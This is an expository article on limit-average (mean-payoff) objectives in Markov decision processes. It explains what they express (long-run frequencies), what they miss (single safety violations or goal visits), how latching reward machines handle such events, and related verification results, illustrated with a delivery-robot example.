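# What limit-average (mean-payoff) objectives capture and what they miss

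## Runs, rewards and the limit average defined

A limit-average, or mean-payoff, objective scores an endless run of a system by its average reward per step as the number of steps grows without bound. It suits systems with no natural finishing time, such as a server, a motor controller or a robot that works in the same building for years. A server's mean response time and the share of its requests that fail are both limit averages. Two research fields rely on such scores. Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Formal verification studies algorithms that prove or disprove that a mathematical model of a system meets a stated requirement.

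Most requirements in verification are about order and repetition. For example, a robot must never end up on the stairs, or it must keep returning to its charger. A limit average is a single number that expresses long-run frequencies very well but cannot express some ordinary requirements. Exactly which requirements it can express depends on definitions that vary slightly between papers.

### Environments, policies and runs

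The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a start state, a finite set of actions and, for every state s, action a and state s′, a fixed probability P(s, a, s′) that taking a in s leads to s′. The agent chooses each action, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

A delivery robot, for example, might move between a hall, an office, a charger and a flight of stairs. In the hall it can wait, drive to the charger or drive to the office. The floor near the office is slippery, so driving to the office gets it there with probability 0.9 and lands it on the stairs with probability 0.1. From the office, the charger or the stairs, the robot can stay put or go back to the hall. These states, actions and probabilities, with the hall as the start state, form a complete MDP.

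A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ …, produced by the agent and chance together. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a function from finite runs to probability distributions over actions, so a policy may use the whole past and may choose at random. Given a policy and an MDP, the probability of a finite beginning of a run is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices and transitions. These probabilities extend in exactly one way to a probability measure on infinite runs, so we can ask how likely the robot is to keep returning to its charger forever.

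Policies differ in how much of the past they use. A memoryless policy (also called positional or stationary in many papers) depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy adds a finite set of memory modes, a rule that updates the mode after each step, and a rule that picks an action from the state and the mode. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) defines policies this way and includes infinite-memory policies by allowing the set of modes to be infinite.

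A memoryless policy without coin tosses always does the same thing in the hall, so the robot cannot serve both the office and the charger. One bit of memory, recording where the robot went last, lets it alternate. Suppose instead that the robot should wait at the charger for 1 step, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, with a trip to the hall between waits. A policy with finitely many modes cannot do this, because the waits grow without limit, but a policy with a step counter can. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) uses the name Markov strategy for a policy whose only memory is a step counter.

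### Labels and five kinds of requirement

A modeller labels the states so that requirements can be written without listing states. For the robot, the labels are the names of the four places. Each run then yields an infinite sequence of labels. A requirement is a set of such sequences, and a policy's value is the probability that it produces a sequence in the set. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard notation for these sets. In LTL, □ means "at every step from now on", ◇ means "at some step from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

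| Requirement | For the robot | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | It never ends up on the stairs | □¬stairs |
| Reachability | It gets to the office at least once | ◇office |
| Recurrence (Büchi) | It visits the charger infinitely often | □◇charger |
| Persistence (co-Büchi) | From some step on it is always at the charger | ◇□charger |
| Parity | It visits the charger infinitely often and the stairs only finitely often | □◇charger ∧ ◇□¬stairs |

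Recurrence and persistence use the same two symbols in opposite order. A robot that shuttles between the hall and the charger forever satisfies recurrence but not persistence.

In a parity condition, each state has a whole-number priority, and a run meets the condition when the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Suppose the hall and the office have priority 1, the charger 2 and the stairs 3. If the robot slips a few times and then only shuttles between the hall and the charger, the run meets the condition, because 2 is the highest priority that occurs infinitely often. A run with endless slips fails, unless the building also has a repair shop with priority 4 that the run visits infinitely often. Recurrence is the parity condition with priority 2 on the label and 1 elsewhere, and persistence is the one with 0 on the label and 1 elsewhere.

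All five requirements are omega-regular, meaning that a finite automaton reading the label sequence can recognise them. Every requirement that LTL can express is omega-regular, including those that mix the patterns above.

### Reward machines and the product

A reward is a number assigned to a step of a run. In the simplest case, it depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Some goals require rewards that also depend on what happened earlier. These can be provided by a reward machine, a finite automaton with its own memory states. At each step, an update rule changes the memory state based on what just happened in the run, and an output rule assigns a reward based on the step and the memory state.

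Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, use the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The environment has two states, road and station. On the road the car can stay or turn in at the station, and from the station it goes back to the road. The LTL formula is (¬p) U (p ∧ ○□¬p), where p stands for petrol, U means "until", ○ means "at the next step" and □ means "always". The formula requires p to hold at some step and at no step before or after it. Their reward machine has three memory states, which count the visits as none, one, or more than one. The reward is 1 for every step in the "one" state and 0 for every other step. A run that visits the station exactly once has a long-run average of 1, and every other run has a long-run average of 0.

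The product of machine and environment is again an ordinary MDP, whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a memory state. When the environment moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), the pair moves to (s′, u′) with the same probability, where u′ is the memory state given by the update rule. The reward in the product depends only on the current pair and the current step. For the car there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, of which 5 can occur, since the car cannot be at the station with a count of zero. A memoryless policy on the product is a finite-memory policy on the original environment, with the machine's memory states as its modes.

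An ordinary reward machine takes states and actions as input, so a designer can tailor it to one particular state space. Alur and colleagues also define an abstract reward machine, whose only input is the labels. The same abstract machine must work in every environment that has those labels.

### The limit average of a single run

Write r₁, r₂, r₃, … for the rewards along a run, whether they come from a plain reward function or from a machine. The limit average of the run is

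liminf (as t → ∞) of (1/t) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ).

The lower limit (liminf) of a sequence of running averages is the largest number c such that, for every ε > 0, the averages eventually stay above c − ε. The upper limit (limsup) is the smallest number c such that, for every ε > 0, the averages eventually stay below c + ε. Both exist for every run with bounded rewards, but an ordinary limit may not.

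A discounted sum multiplies the reward i steps ahead by γⁱ for some γ between 0 and 1, so early steps dominate. A total reward adds up all the rewards without dividing. In a limit average, the weight of any fixed step shrinks to zero, so the value is prefix-independent, meaning that changing finitely many steps at the start does not affect it. Total reward may not converge. Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987), in *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game*, give the example of a loop whose rewards alternate between 2 and −2, with partial sums 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. They propose averaging the partial sums, which gives 1 if the loop starts with 2 and −1 if it starts with −2, while the limit average is 0 in both cases.

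The lower limit of the running averages is different from the lower limit of the rewards themselves. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010), in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, define both and note that persistence and recurrence are special cases of the lower and upper limits of raw rewards. If the robot earns 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere, the raw rewards have lower limit 1 exactly when it eventually parks at the charger for good (persistence), and upper limit 1 exactly when it keeps coming back (recurrence). A robot that alternates between hall and charger has raw rewards with lower limit 0 and upper limit 1, and a limit average of 1/2. Unlike the limits of the raw rewards, the limit average does not express persistence or recurrence.

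### Running averages that never settle

Why the definition needs a lower limit at all becomes clear from a sequence of 0s and 1s in alternating blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on:

0, 1 1, 0 0 0 0, 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1, …

The robot produces this sequence if it spends 1 step in the hall, 2 at the charger, 4 in the hall, 8 at the charger, and keeps doubling. At the end of a block of 1s with length 2ᵏ, the run is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 steps long. The number of 1s so far is 2 + 8 + 32 + … + 2ᵏ, which equals two thirds of 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, so the running average is exactly 2/3. During the next block of 0s, the run roughly doubles in length while the number of 1s stays the same, so the average falls to just under 1/3. It is 2/7 after 7 steps, 10/31 after 31 and 42/127 after 127. The lower limit is therefore 1/3 and the upper limit is 2/3, so the average has no plain limit.

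Venel and Ziliotto (2020), in *History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs*, describe the lower limit (liminf) as the choice of a decision-maker who is pessimistic about the length of the game, and the upper limit (limsup) as the choice of an optimist. If someone else may stop the run at any late step and take the average so far, the lower limit is roughly what the agent can count on. Brázdil and colleagues point out that the lower limit for rewards r equals minus the upper limit for rewards −r, so a cautious bound on a cost, such as a failure rate or a power bill, uses limsup. In many proofs the choice makes no difference. For example, Chatterjee and colleagues define their limit average by liminf and remark that all their results also hold for limsup.

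### Three objectives under one name

A policy produces many possible runs, each with its own limit average. Papers condense these runs into a single score for the policy in at least three ways, often under the same name.

The expected pathwise limit average takes the lower limit along each run and then averages over runs:

E( liminf (1/t)(r₁ + … + rₜ) ).

The liminf of expected averages reverses the order. It first computes, for every t, the expected average of the first t rewards, and then takes the lower limit of that one sequence of numbers:

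liminf E( (1/t)(r₁ + … + rₜ) ).

The satisfaction probability fixes a threshold η and asks how likely a run is to meet it:

Pr( liminf (1/t)(r₁ + … + rₜ) ≥ η ).

Alur et al. and Le et al., who write about reinforcement learning, use the liminf of expected averages. Brázdil et al., who come from verification, study both the expected pathwise limit average and the satisfaction probability.

The expected limit average of a run can differ from the lower limit of the expected running average. Suppose a fair coin decides at the start whether the run follows the block sequence above or its complement, with 0s and 1s exchanged. In either case the running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so every run has a limit average of 1/3, and the expected limit average is also 1/3. But exactly one of the two sequences has reward 1 at each step, so the expected reward is always 1/2. The expected running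 average is therefore also always 1/2, and so is its lower limit. The same policy in the same environment scores 1/3 if the lower limit is taken before the expectation and 1/2 if the expectation is taken first, even though no run has a limit average above 1/3.

Venel and Ziliotto construct a more extreme case, in an environment whose state the agent cannot observe. One hidden state gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1, each is equally likely at the start, and the agent can only stay or switch. It stays for longer and longer blocks, the nth of length 2 to the power n², and switches once after each. Because each block is eventually far longer than all the earlier ones combined, the running average keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. The upper limit is therefore 1 and the lower limit 0 on every run, while the expected average is again 1/2 at every step. By Fatou's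 lemma, a standard result of integration theory, the expected lower limit can fall below the lower limit of the expectations, as it does here, but can never exceed it when rewards are bounded.

The satisfaction probability differs from both expectations even when the averages converge. Suppose one policy has a limit average of 0.5 with certainty, and another leads with equal probability to a state that gives reward 0 forever or a state that gives reward 1 forever. Both have an expected limit average of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, the first policy succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 1/2. At a threshold of 0.6, the first never succeeds, while the second still succeeds with probability 1/2. Brázdil and colleagues make the same point with a file server that gives each user a 20% chance of a connection at 2000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second.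 The expected rate is 416 kB per second, which no user ever gets. That figure is useful to the administrator, who cares about total traffic, but a user who needs at least 1500 kB per second needs to know that the chance of getting it is 20%.

The definition has varied since the early literature. Gillette's chapter *Stochastic Games with Zero Stop Probabilities* (1958, often cited as 1957) introduced the criterion to the theory of stochastic games, in which two opposed players share control of a chance-driven system. Venel and Ziliotto credit Gillette with the expected pathwise version. Thuijsman and Vrieze present Gillette's best-known example, the "big match", using the liminf of expected averages, and add that Mertens and Neyman later proved that the two versions give such games the same value.

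Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1979), in *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games*, moved the criterion to a setting without chance, and Ohlmann (2023), in *Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs*, credits them with introducing the mean-payoff objective. In their game, two players take turns pushing a pawn along the edges of a finite graph with a number on each edge. The first player loses the upper limit of the averages and the second wins the lower limit, so each is judged by the limit that is worse for them. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski prove that there is a value v which both players can secure with memoryless strategies. Their proof uses a finite companion game that stops when the pawn closes a loop, and the outcome is the average of that loop. A player who can keep every loop average at or below v in the companion game can also keep the upper limit at or below v in the endless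 game. This is because any long play splits into such loops plus a leftover piece of bounded length, whose effect on the average shrinks to zero as the play continues.

### When the two expectations agree

The coin example relied on a policy that counts without bound. The two expectations are always equal under a finite-memory policy in a finite MDP.

Such a policy turns the environment into a finite Markov chain, where each state consists of an environment state, a memory mode and a chosen action. With probability 1, the run eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of chain states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. By the ergodic theorem, the law of large numbers for Markov chains, the running average of almost every run in a recurrent class C converges to the same constant g(C), which depends only on how often the chain visits each state in the long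 run. The lower limit, upper limit and plain limit therefore coincide with probability 1. Rewards in a finite model are bounded, so the dominated convergence theorem lets us swap the limit and the expectation. Both expectations equal the sum, over all recurrent classes C, of g(C) times the probability that the run enters C. Brázdil and colleagues use the same two theorems to compute how often a policy takes each action.

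The satisfaction probability adds up the probabilities of the classes whose constant g(C) meets the threshold, however large the margin, so the steady 0.5 and the gamble remain as different as before.

For infinite-memory policies, the best achievable value is still the same under both expectations, a result Venel and Ziliotto recall for all finite environments, including those with hidden states. But a policy can be optimal under one expectation and not the other. For example, suppose a machine has one state and two actions, work for reward 1 and idle for reward 0. Time is divided into blocks of length 2, 4, 8 and so on. At the start of the nth block, the policy decides independently, with probability 1/n, to idle through the whole block; otherwise it works. The chance of idling tends to zero, so the expected running average tends to 1, the best possible score. But the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3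 + … diverges, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma almost every run contains infinitely many idle blocks. Each idle block is longer than all the time before it, so the running average is below 1/2 when the block ends. The policy is therefore optimal by the liminf of expected averages but scores at most 1/2 by the expected pathwise limit average. Anyone who claims that a reward scheme has the right optimal policies has to say which expectation is meant and which policies are allowed.

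### Thresholds, strict and non-strict

A threshold turns the limit average into a yes-or-no requirement on runs. Chatterjee and colleagues call the set of label sequences whose value is at least η the cut-point language, a term they borrow from the theory of probabilistic automata. Making the inequality strict ("more than η") gives a different objective and can reverse the ranking of two policies. At η = 0.5, the steady policy meets the non-strict requirement with probability 1, and the gamble meets it with probability 1/2. Under the strict requirement, the steady policy's probability drops to 0, while the gamble's stays at 1/2.

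Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, warn that results for one of the objectives "at least 0" and "more than 0" need not carry over to the other. Their example is a run with reward −1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and reward 0 at all others. Its average tends to 0, so the run meets "at least 0" despite infinitely many penalties, but fails "more than 0". An optimal policy may need infinite memory when the non-strict form, "at least 0", is combined with a parity condition.

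The distinction between > η and ≥ η disappears when the threshold η is isolated, which Chatterjee and colleagues define to mean that no label sequence has a value within some small distance of η. The petrol-station machine's only possible averages are 0 and 1, so any threshold strictly between them is isolated. Such a threshold selects the same runs with or without equality, and still does if the rewards change slightly.

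## Single events: one safety violation, one visit to a goal

One step on the stairs violates the safety requirement "never on the stairs", and one step in the office satisfies the reachability requirement "at least once in the office". A limit average of rewards on states or transitions cannot express either requirement in general, because no finite part of a run affects the average.

### Why a finite beginning drops out

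The running average of a run's rewards after t steps is Aₜ = (r₁ + … + rₜ)/t. If two runs earn the same rewards from step k + 1 onwards, their sums differ by a fixed number D for every t ≥ k. Their values of Aₜ therefore differ by D/t, which tends to zero, so their running averages have the same lower limit and the same upper limit.

Deleting the first k steps takes a little more care, because every later reward moves k places forward. The average of the first t rewards of the shortened run is

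((t + k)/t) · Aₜ₊ₖ − (r₁ + … + rₖ)/t.

The last term is a fixed sum divided by t, so it tends to zero. The factor (t + k)/t tends to 1, and Aₜ₊ₖ stays bounded because the rewards in a finite model are bounded. The shortened run therefore has the same lower limit as the original. Adding k steps at the start is the same operation in reverse, so the limit average is prefix-independent. Since a run and its altered version have equal values, no threshold can separate them.

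A run with a loss of 1,000 at step one and a reward of 1 at every later step has a running average of 1 − 1,001/t after t steps. The average is −0.001 after a thousand steps, 0.8999 after ten thousand and 0.998999 after a million. Its limit is 1, the same as for a run with a reward of 1 at every step. If the loss is a billion, the limit is still 1, but the average takes about a trillion steps to come within 0.001 of it.

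### No penalty or bonus is large enough

Let π be an optimal policy for the delivery robot under any choice of transition rewards. A second policy could first send the robot towards the office and back to the hall, then follow π as if the run had just begun. The two extra steps do not affect the limit average, so this policy is also optimal, but it has at least a 10% chance of putting the robot on the stairs. The robot could avoid this risk by driving to the charger and parking there. So for any choice of rewards, at least one optimal policy fails to maximise the probability of staying off the stairs, and a learning algorithm that optimises only the average may learn that policy.

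A reward can draw an agent to a goal where it can stay, because the agent receives the reward at every step it stays there. A robot that receives 1 per step in the office and 0 elsewhere will keep trying until it gets there. But a reward for one brief visit doesn't change the limit average. Suppose the robot must end up in a parking bay that it can never leave, and may drop off a parcel at a desk on the way. It receives the same rewards in the bay whether or not it delivers the parcel, so both routes have the same limit average, whatever bonus the designer attaches to the desk.

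### What a limit average does penalise

Prefix independence means that two runs with the same later rewards have the same limit average. But in an MDP, an early action can change which later rewards are available. One bad step can therefore lead to a state with a much lower value, where the value of a state is the best limit average that any policy can achieve from it.

Suppose the robot earns 1 per step at the charger and 0 elsewhere, and a fall on the stairs disables it for good. Driving straight to the charger scores 1. Visiting the office first scores 0.9, because one time in ten the robot falls and never reaches the charger. The difference comes entirely from lost time at the charger. If a caretaker always put the robot back on its wheels, both routes would score 1, even though the robot would fall just as often.

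A violation can also be optimal if it makes a higher long-run average possible. For example, breaking a glass door might give the robot a shorter route and raise its long-run rate from 0.50 to 0.51 deliveries per step. With a reward of 1 per delivery, every optimal policy then breaks the door, even with a one-off penalty of a billion for the broken glass.

Violations that recur at a positive frequency do lower the average. For example, a loss of 1,000 once every 10,000 steps lowers it by 0.1. Under a finite-memory policy, the run eventually enters a recurrent class, and a violation inside that class recurs at a positive frequency. Violations before that point do not affect the average, however many there are. With infinite memory, even infinitely many violations can leave the average unchanged if they become rare enough.

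### Exactly one visit to the petrol station

The car from the first section, which should visit a petrol station exactly once, is a simple example of a requirement that cannot be captured by any memoryless reward. Le and colleagues prove that, even though the car's environment is deterministic, no reward function on the transitions makes every optimal policy meet this requirement (their Proposition 4).

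Suppose such a reward function exists, and let x be the reward for staying on the road for one step. A policy that meets the requirement with certainty stays on the road for some number of steps, turns in once, returns and then stays on the road forever. Its limit average is x, the same as that of a policy that never leaves the road. If the one-visit policies are optimal, then so is the policy with no visits, which contradicts the assumption because that policy meets the requirement with probability 0.

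Each attempt to choose the rewards fails. Let y be the average reward over the two-step trip into the station and back.

- If y is greater than x, the best policy turns in at every opportunity, so a generous bonus for the visit produces endless visits.
- If y is less than x, the best average is x, and the car gets it with no visits, one visit or fifty.
- If y equals x, every policy scores the same.

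The designer in this proof knows the environment completely, which makes the result stronger than it needs to be for reinforcement learning, where the agent has to discover the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues therefore define an optimality-preserving translation as a rule that produces rewards using the states, actions, labels and requirement but not the probabilities. For every possible set of probabilities, every policy that is optimal for those rewards must also maximise the probability of meeting the requirement.

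### A requirement that also ignores the beginning

Memoryless rewards do not work for all prefix-independent requirements, at least when the designer does not know the probabilities, as Le and colleagues show in an appendix (Proposition 19). So the problem is not limited to requirements like "exactly once", which depend on the beginning of a run although the limit average does not.

In their example, a label c must occur infinitely often. The agent has two actions in the start state. Action a leads with probability p₁ to a state where c occurs at every later step; otherwise c never occurs. Action b leaves the agent at the start with probability p₂, and otherwise sends it through a side state and back, with c occurring once on the way. If the agent always chooses b, it meets the requirement with probability 1 whenever p₂ is less than 1, because it passes through the side state infinitely often.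 If it always chooses a, the probability is p₁.

Let g be the reward per step in the state that action a leads to, and h the reward for a step in which b leaves the agent at the start. When p₁ = p₂ = 1, a always succeeds and b never leaves the start, so g must be greater than h for the rewards to favour the right action. If both probabilities are instead very slightly below 1, the average from always choosing a stays close to g, and the average from always choosing b stays close to h, because the agent rarely passes through the side state. Action a therefore still earns more. But b now meets the requirement with probability 1 and a only with probability p₁, so the rewards favour the wrong action.

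A large bonus for the side state works only for some values of p₂. Let g be 1, let the side trip have a reward of 1,000, let all other rewards be 0, and let p₁ be 0.99. If p₂ is 0.999, the agent makes a side trip about once every 1,001 steps, so b averages 0.999, which is more than a's average of 0.99. If p₂ is 0.9999, the side trips come about once every 10,001 steps and b averages only 0.1. A designer who knew p₂ could make the bonus large enough for this environment, but no single bonus is large enough for every p₂ below 1. The petrol-station proof doesn't depend on the designer lacking such knowledge, so in that respect it is the stronger of the two results.

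### Machines that latch

A reward machine can make a single event change the limit average by using a latch, a memory state that it never leaves. For reachability, Alur and colleagues use two memory states. The machine starts in one that gives reward 0 per step and, when the goal label occurs, moves permanently to one that gives reward 1 per step (Theorem 2). This is an abstract reward machine, so the same design works in every environment that has the label.

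The limit average of a policy under this machine equals the probability of reaching the goal. Let pᵢ be the probability that the goal label has occurred by step i, with steps numbered so that the machine gives reward 1 at step i exactly when this has happened, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward at step i is then pᵢ, and the expected running average after t steps is (p₁ + … + pₜ)/t. The pᵢ never decrease and converge to the probability p that the run ever reaches the goal. The running averages of a convergent sequence converge to the same limit, so the expected running average also converges to p.

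All three objectives called "limit average" have the same value here. A run's limit average is 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. The expected pathwise limit average is therefore also p, as is the probability of meeting any threshold greater than 0 and at most 1.

For safety, Alur and colleagues replace every reward r by 1 − r. The resulting machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the bad label occurs and 0 forever after, so the limit average is the probability that the bad label never occurs. A robot that makes one trip to the office and then parks at the charger scores 0.9. With three trips it scores 0.9³ = 0.729. If it keeps making trips forever, it scores 0, because the bad label will eventually occur.

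Discounting does not give the same result, even with a latch. Suppose one route to a goal succeeds immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success at each step, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. With the latching machine, a discount factor of 0.99, and rewards scaled so that reaching the goal immediately is worth 1, the quick route is worth 0.9 and the slow one only about 0.09. Under the limit average, the quick route scores 0.9 and the slow one scores 1, which are their probabilities of reaching the goal. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine with discounting is optimality-preserving for reachability under every set of transition probabilities, and they note that the proof adapts easily to safety (Theorem 1).

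### How a prefix-independent score can depend on one event

With the latch, one early event decides the whole score, but the limit average is still prefix-independent in the rewards. Altering the first thousand rewards that the machine outputs would not change the score. But if the bad label occurs at step 5, the machine outputs 0 instead of 1 at every step from then on, so a change to one label alters infinitely many rewards.

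The product of robot and machine contains two copies of the building, one for before the first slip and one for after. The robot moves from the first copy to the second when it slips, and it can never go back. Every step in the first copy gives a reward of 1, and every step in the second gives 0. A slip that the robot could recover from in the original environment is now irreversible, like the fall that disabled it for good in the earlier example. The rewards in the product are memoryless again, and they work because the machine has added this lasting consequence.

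The petrol-station machine from the first section uses the same idea twice, since its count of visits can go up but never down.

### What the latch costs

The latch records only whether the event occurred. A robot that reaches the office at step 10 and one that reaches it at step one billion both score 1. After two billion steps, the first robot's running average is just under 1 and the second's is about one half, but both converge to 1.

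Because a finite delay doesn't change the limit average, algorithms that choose one action at a time can fail. Before the robot reaches the office, the best average it can attain from the hall is 1, and this is still true if it waits another step. A robot that accepts any action that preserves the best attainable average can therefore wait in the hall forever and score 0. A sound algorithm has to check that the whole policy achieves that average, and a designer who wants the robot to reach the goal soon has to add something that rewards early arrival.

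With the safety machine, every continuation after the first violation scores 0, so once a robot has slipped, its score is the same whether it drives carefully afterwards or slips a thousand more times. Policies can also be indistinguishable from the start. If every available action carries at least a one-in-a-million chance of a slip, then a slip is certain in the long run and every policy scores 0. A robot that slips once in ten years then scores the same as one that slips every morning.

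A designer could give a small reward for good behaviour after a violation, but the score would no longer be the probability of safety, and the ranking of policies could change. Suppose policy A stays safe with probability 0.95, and a fall under A disables the robot. Policy B stays safe with probability 0.945, and after a fall the robot can still park at the charger. If parking after a fall earns a reward of 0.1 per step, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.945 + 0.055 × 0.1 = 0.9505, so B ranks higher even though it is less safe. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the designer cares about what happens after a fall, which the safety requirement alone does not specify.

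### What a finite log can refute

In verification, a yes-or-no requirement is a safety requirement in the general sense if every violation shows up after finitely many steps, and a liveness requirement if no finite beginning rules out success. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) extends both notions to numerical scores. The paper describes a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that follows a run step by step and tracks which scores are still possible.

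Let Φ(w) be the score of an infinite sequence w. The score is safe if every false claim of the form "Φ(w) is at least v" can be refuted by some finite beginning of w. That is, whenever Φ(w) < v, there is a finite beginning u of w such that the supremum of Φ(uw′) over all continuations w′ is less than v. The score is live if, for every w that scores below the highest possible value, there is at least one false claim of this form that no finite beginning of w refutes. Co-safety and co-liveness are defined in the same way for claims of the form "Φ(w) is at most v", with the infimum in place of the supremum and the lowest possible value in place of the highest.

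The minimum response time of a server, for example, is safe, because one reply after 3 ticks refutes every claim that the minimum is 4 or more. The maximum is co-safe, because one wait of 10 ticks refutes every claim that the maximum is 9 or less. The average response time is both live and co-live, and no finite log can refute a lower or upper bound on it. The average can be infinite even when the server answers every request, for instance if the waits are 1, 2, 3 ticks and so on.

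Boker and colleagues prove that every prefix-independent score is live and co-live (Proposition 5.11). After any finite beginning, the limit average depends only on the continuation, so if every continuation is possible, the attainable scores are the same as at the start. A year of logs, whether flawless or full of failures, then rules out neither the best nor the worst long-run average. Estimating a limit average from data therefore requires an extra assumption, such as that a fixed Markov chain generates the run.

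The result does not carry over to every limit-average automaton. In the work of Boker and colleagues, this is a finite automaton with a rational number on each transition, and it scores a sequence by the limit average of the numbers along its path. If the automaton has several possible paths, the best one counts. An abstract reward machine with rational rewards is an automaton of this kind with only one path per sequence. Such automata can fall into any of three classes:

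| Machine for the robot | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 until the first slip, then 0 | Safe | The slip refutes the claim "at least 1" |
| Pays 0 until the first visit to the office, then 1 | Live | A robot that has not reached the office may still do so |
| Pays 1 per step at the charger until the first slip, then always 0 | Neither | A slip refutes every claim above 0, but without a slip a low average never shows |

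Boker and colleagues construct an automaton's safety closure, the smallest safe score that is never below the original, to find out what finite observation can refute. They compute the best value attainable from each state and write it on every transition into that state. Along any path these numbers can only fall or stay the same, and there are finitely many of them, so they eventually become constant. Their minimum is then also their limit average, so a limit-average automaton can express the closure as well. The construction takes polynomial time.

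An automaton is safe exactly when it gives every sequence the same score as its closure does. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary limit-average automata always give the same score, so Boker and colleagues rely on the special form of the closure. They first make the closure deterministic, so that it has one path per sequence, then subtract its numbers from those of the original automaton and test whether the result scores 0 on every sequence. The first step can make the closure exponentially larger, and the full safety check runs in exponential space. Checking liveness is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be done in polynomial space and is at least as hard as every other problem that can.

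They also prove that every score is the minimum of its safety closure and a live score. For the charger machine in the last row of the table, the closure is 1 on runs without a slip and 0 on all others. The live score is the long-run share of time at the charger on runs without a slip, and 1 on all others. The minimum of the two is the original score. A monitor can enforce the closure by raising an alarm at the first slip, but it can never establish that the long-run share of time at the charger is too low.

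In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues study "absolute liveness" requirements, which no finite beginning of a run can violate. They consider these requirements a natural fit for tasks that continue without end. "Never on the stairs" is not an absolute liveness requirement, because a single visit to the stairs violates it.

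## Long-run frequencies, which the limit average expresses

A limit average measures how often an event recurs, and no single occurrence affects it. Suppose a step has reward 1 if the label a holds and 0 otherwise. Then the sum r₁ + … + rₜ is the number of steps among the first t at which a holds, the running average is the fraction of such steps, and the limit average is the long-run frequency of a. If the running average does not converge, the limit average is its limit inferior.

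Changing the rewards lets the limit average measure other rates. To bound a failure rate, Chatterjee and colleagues put weight 1 on a failure symbol and 0 on all others. They also model a motor with separate weights for staying on, staying off and changing mode, so that the limit average is the mean energy use per step.

Ratios need a small trick, because a limit average divides by the number of steps. Suppose a server should answer at least 95% of its requests. Let each answer have reward +1, each request reward −0.95, and set the threshold at 0. With Rₜ requests and Aₜ answers in the first t steps, the running average is

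(Aₜ − 0.95·Rₜ)/t = (Rₜ/t) · (Aₜ/Rₜ − 0.95).

A limit-average objective can express the requirement that a server answer at least 95% of requests in the long run. Let Rₜ be the number of requests in the first t steps and Aₜ the number of those answered. The objective requires the limit of (Aₜ − 0.95Rₜ)/t to be at least 0. If one step in ten brings a request and the server answers 96% of them, this average tends to 0.1 × (0.96 − 0.95) = 0.001. At 94% it tends to −0.001. The two conditions are equivalent as long as requests keep a positive long-run frequency. If requests become so rare that Rₜ/t tends to 0, the average also tends to 0, and the run meets the objective even if the server answers nothing.

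Conversely, every limit average of rational rewards is a frequency, up to a change of scale. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that any limit-average automaton with rational weights between 0 and 1 has an equivalent one whose weights are all 0 or 1. The new automaton stores in its state the part of the reward it has not yet output, and outputs a 1 whenever the stored amount reaches 1. For a constant reward of 0.75, it outputs 0, 1, 1, 1 repeatedly. The weights have a common denominator, so the stored amount can take only finitely many values. The old and new sums never differ by more than 1, so the difference between their averages tends to 0. The same reduction fails for discounted sums.

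### Stationary distributions

Under a finite-memory policy in a finite MDP, almost every run enters a recurrent class C, and its running average converges to a constant g(C). The stationary distribution of the class gives the value of that constant. It assigns each state s in C a share μ(s) so that the shares add up to 1 and one more step of the chain leaves them unchanged:

μ(s′) = Σₛ μ(s) · P(s, s′) for every s′ in C.

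Each recurrent class has exactly one such distribution, and μ(s) is the frequency of s on almost every run that enters the class. The limit average is therefore g(C) = Σₛ μ(s) · r(s).

Suppose the delivery robot heads for the office whenever it is in the hall, and returns to the hall on the next step from wherever it ends up. The equations give μ(office) = 0.9·μ(hall) and μ(stairs) = 0.1·μ(hall), so the robot spends 0.5 of its time in the hall, 0.45 in the office and 0.05 on the stairs. With reward 1 in the office and −2 on the stairs, the limit average is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. The probability that the robot is in the hall at a given step alternates between 1 and 0 forever, but the share of time it spends there converges to 0.5.

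### A linear program over frequencies

A designer who wants the best policy under a frequency requirement can search over frequencies directly. Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a. In the simplest case, every memoryless policy leads to a single recurrent class. The achievable shares are then exactly the solutions of

Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · P(s, a, s′) for every state s′,

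Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) = 1, and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for all s and a.

The first line requires the agent to leave each state as often as it arrives. The limit average to maximise, Σ r(s, a)·x(s, a), is linear in x, and a requirement such as "at least 25% of the time at the charger" adds one linear inequality. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. A solution gives a policy in which the agent takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b). In states with share zero, it can take any action.

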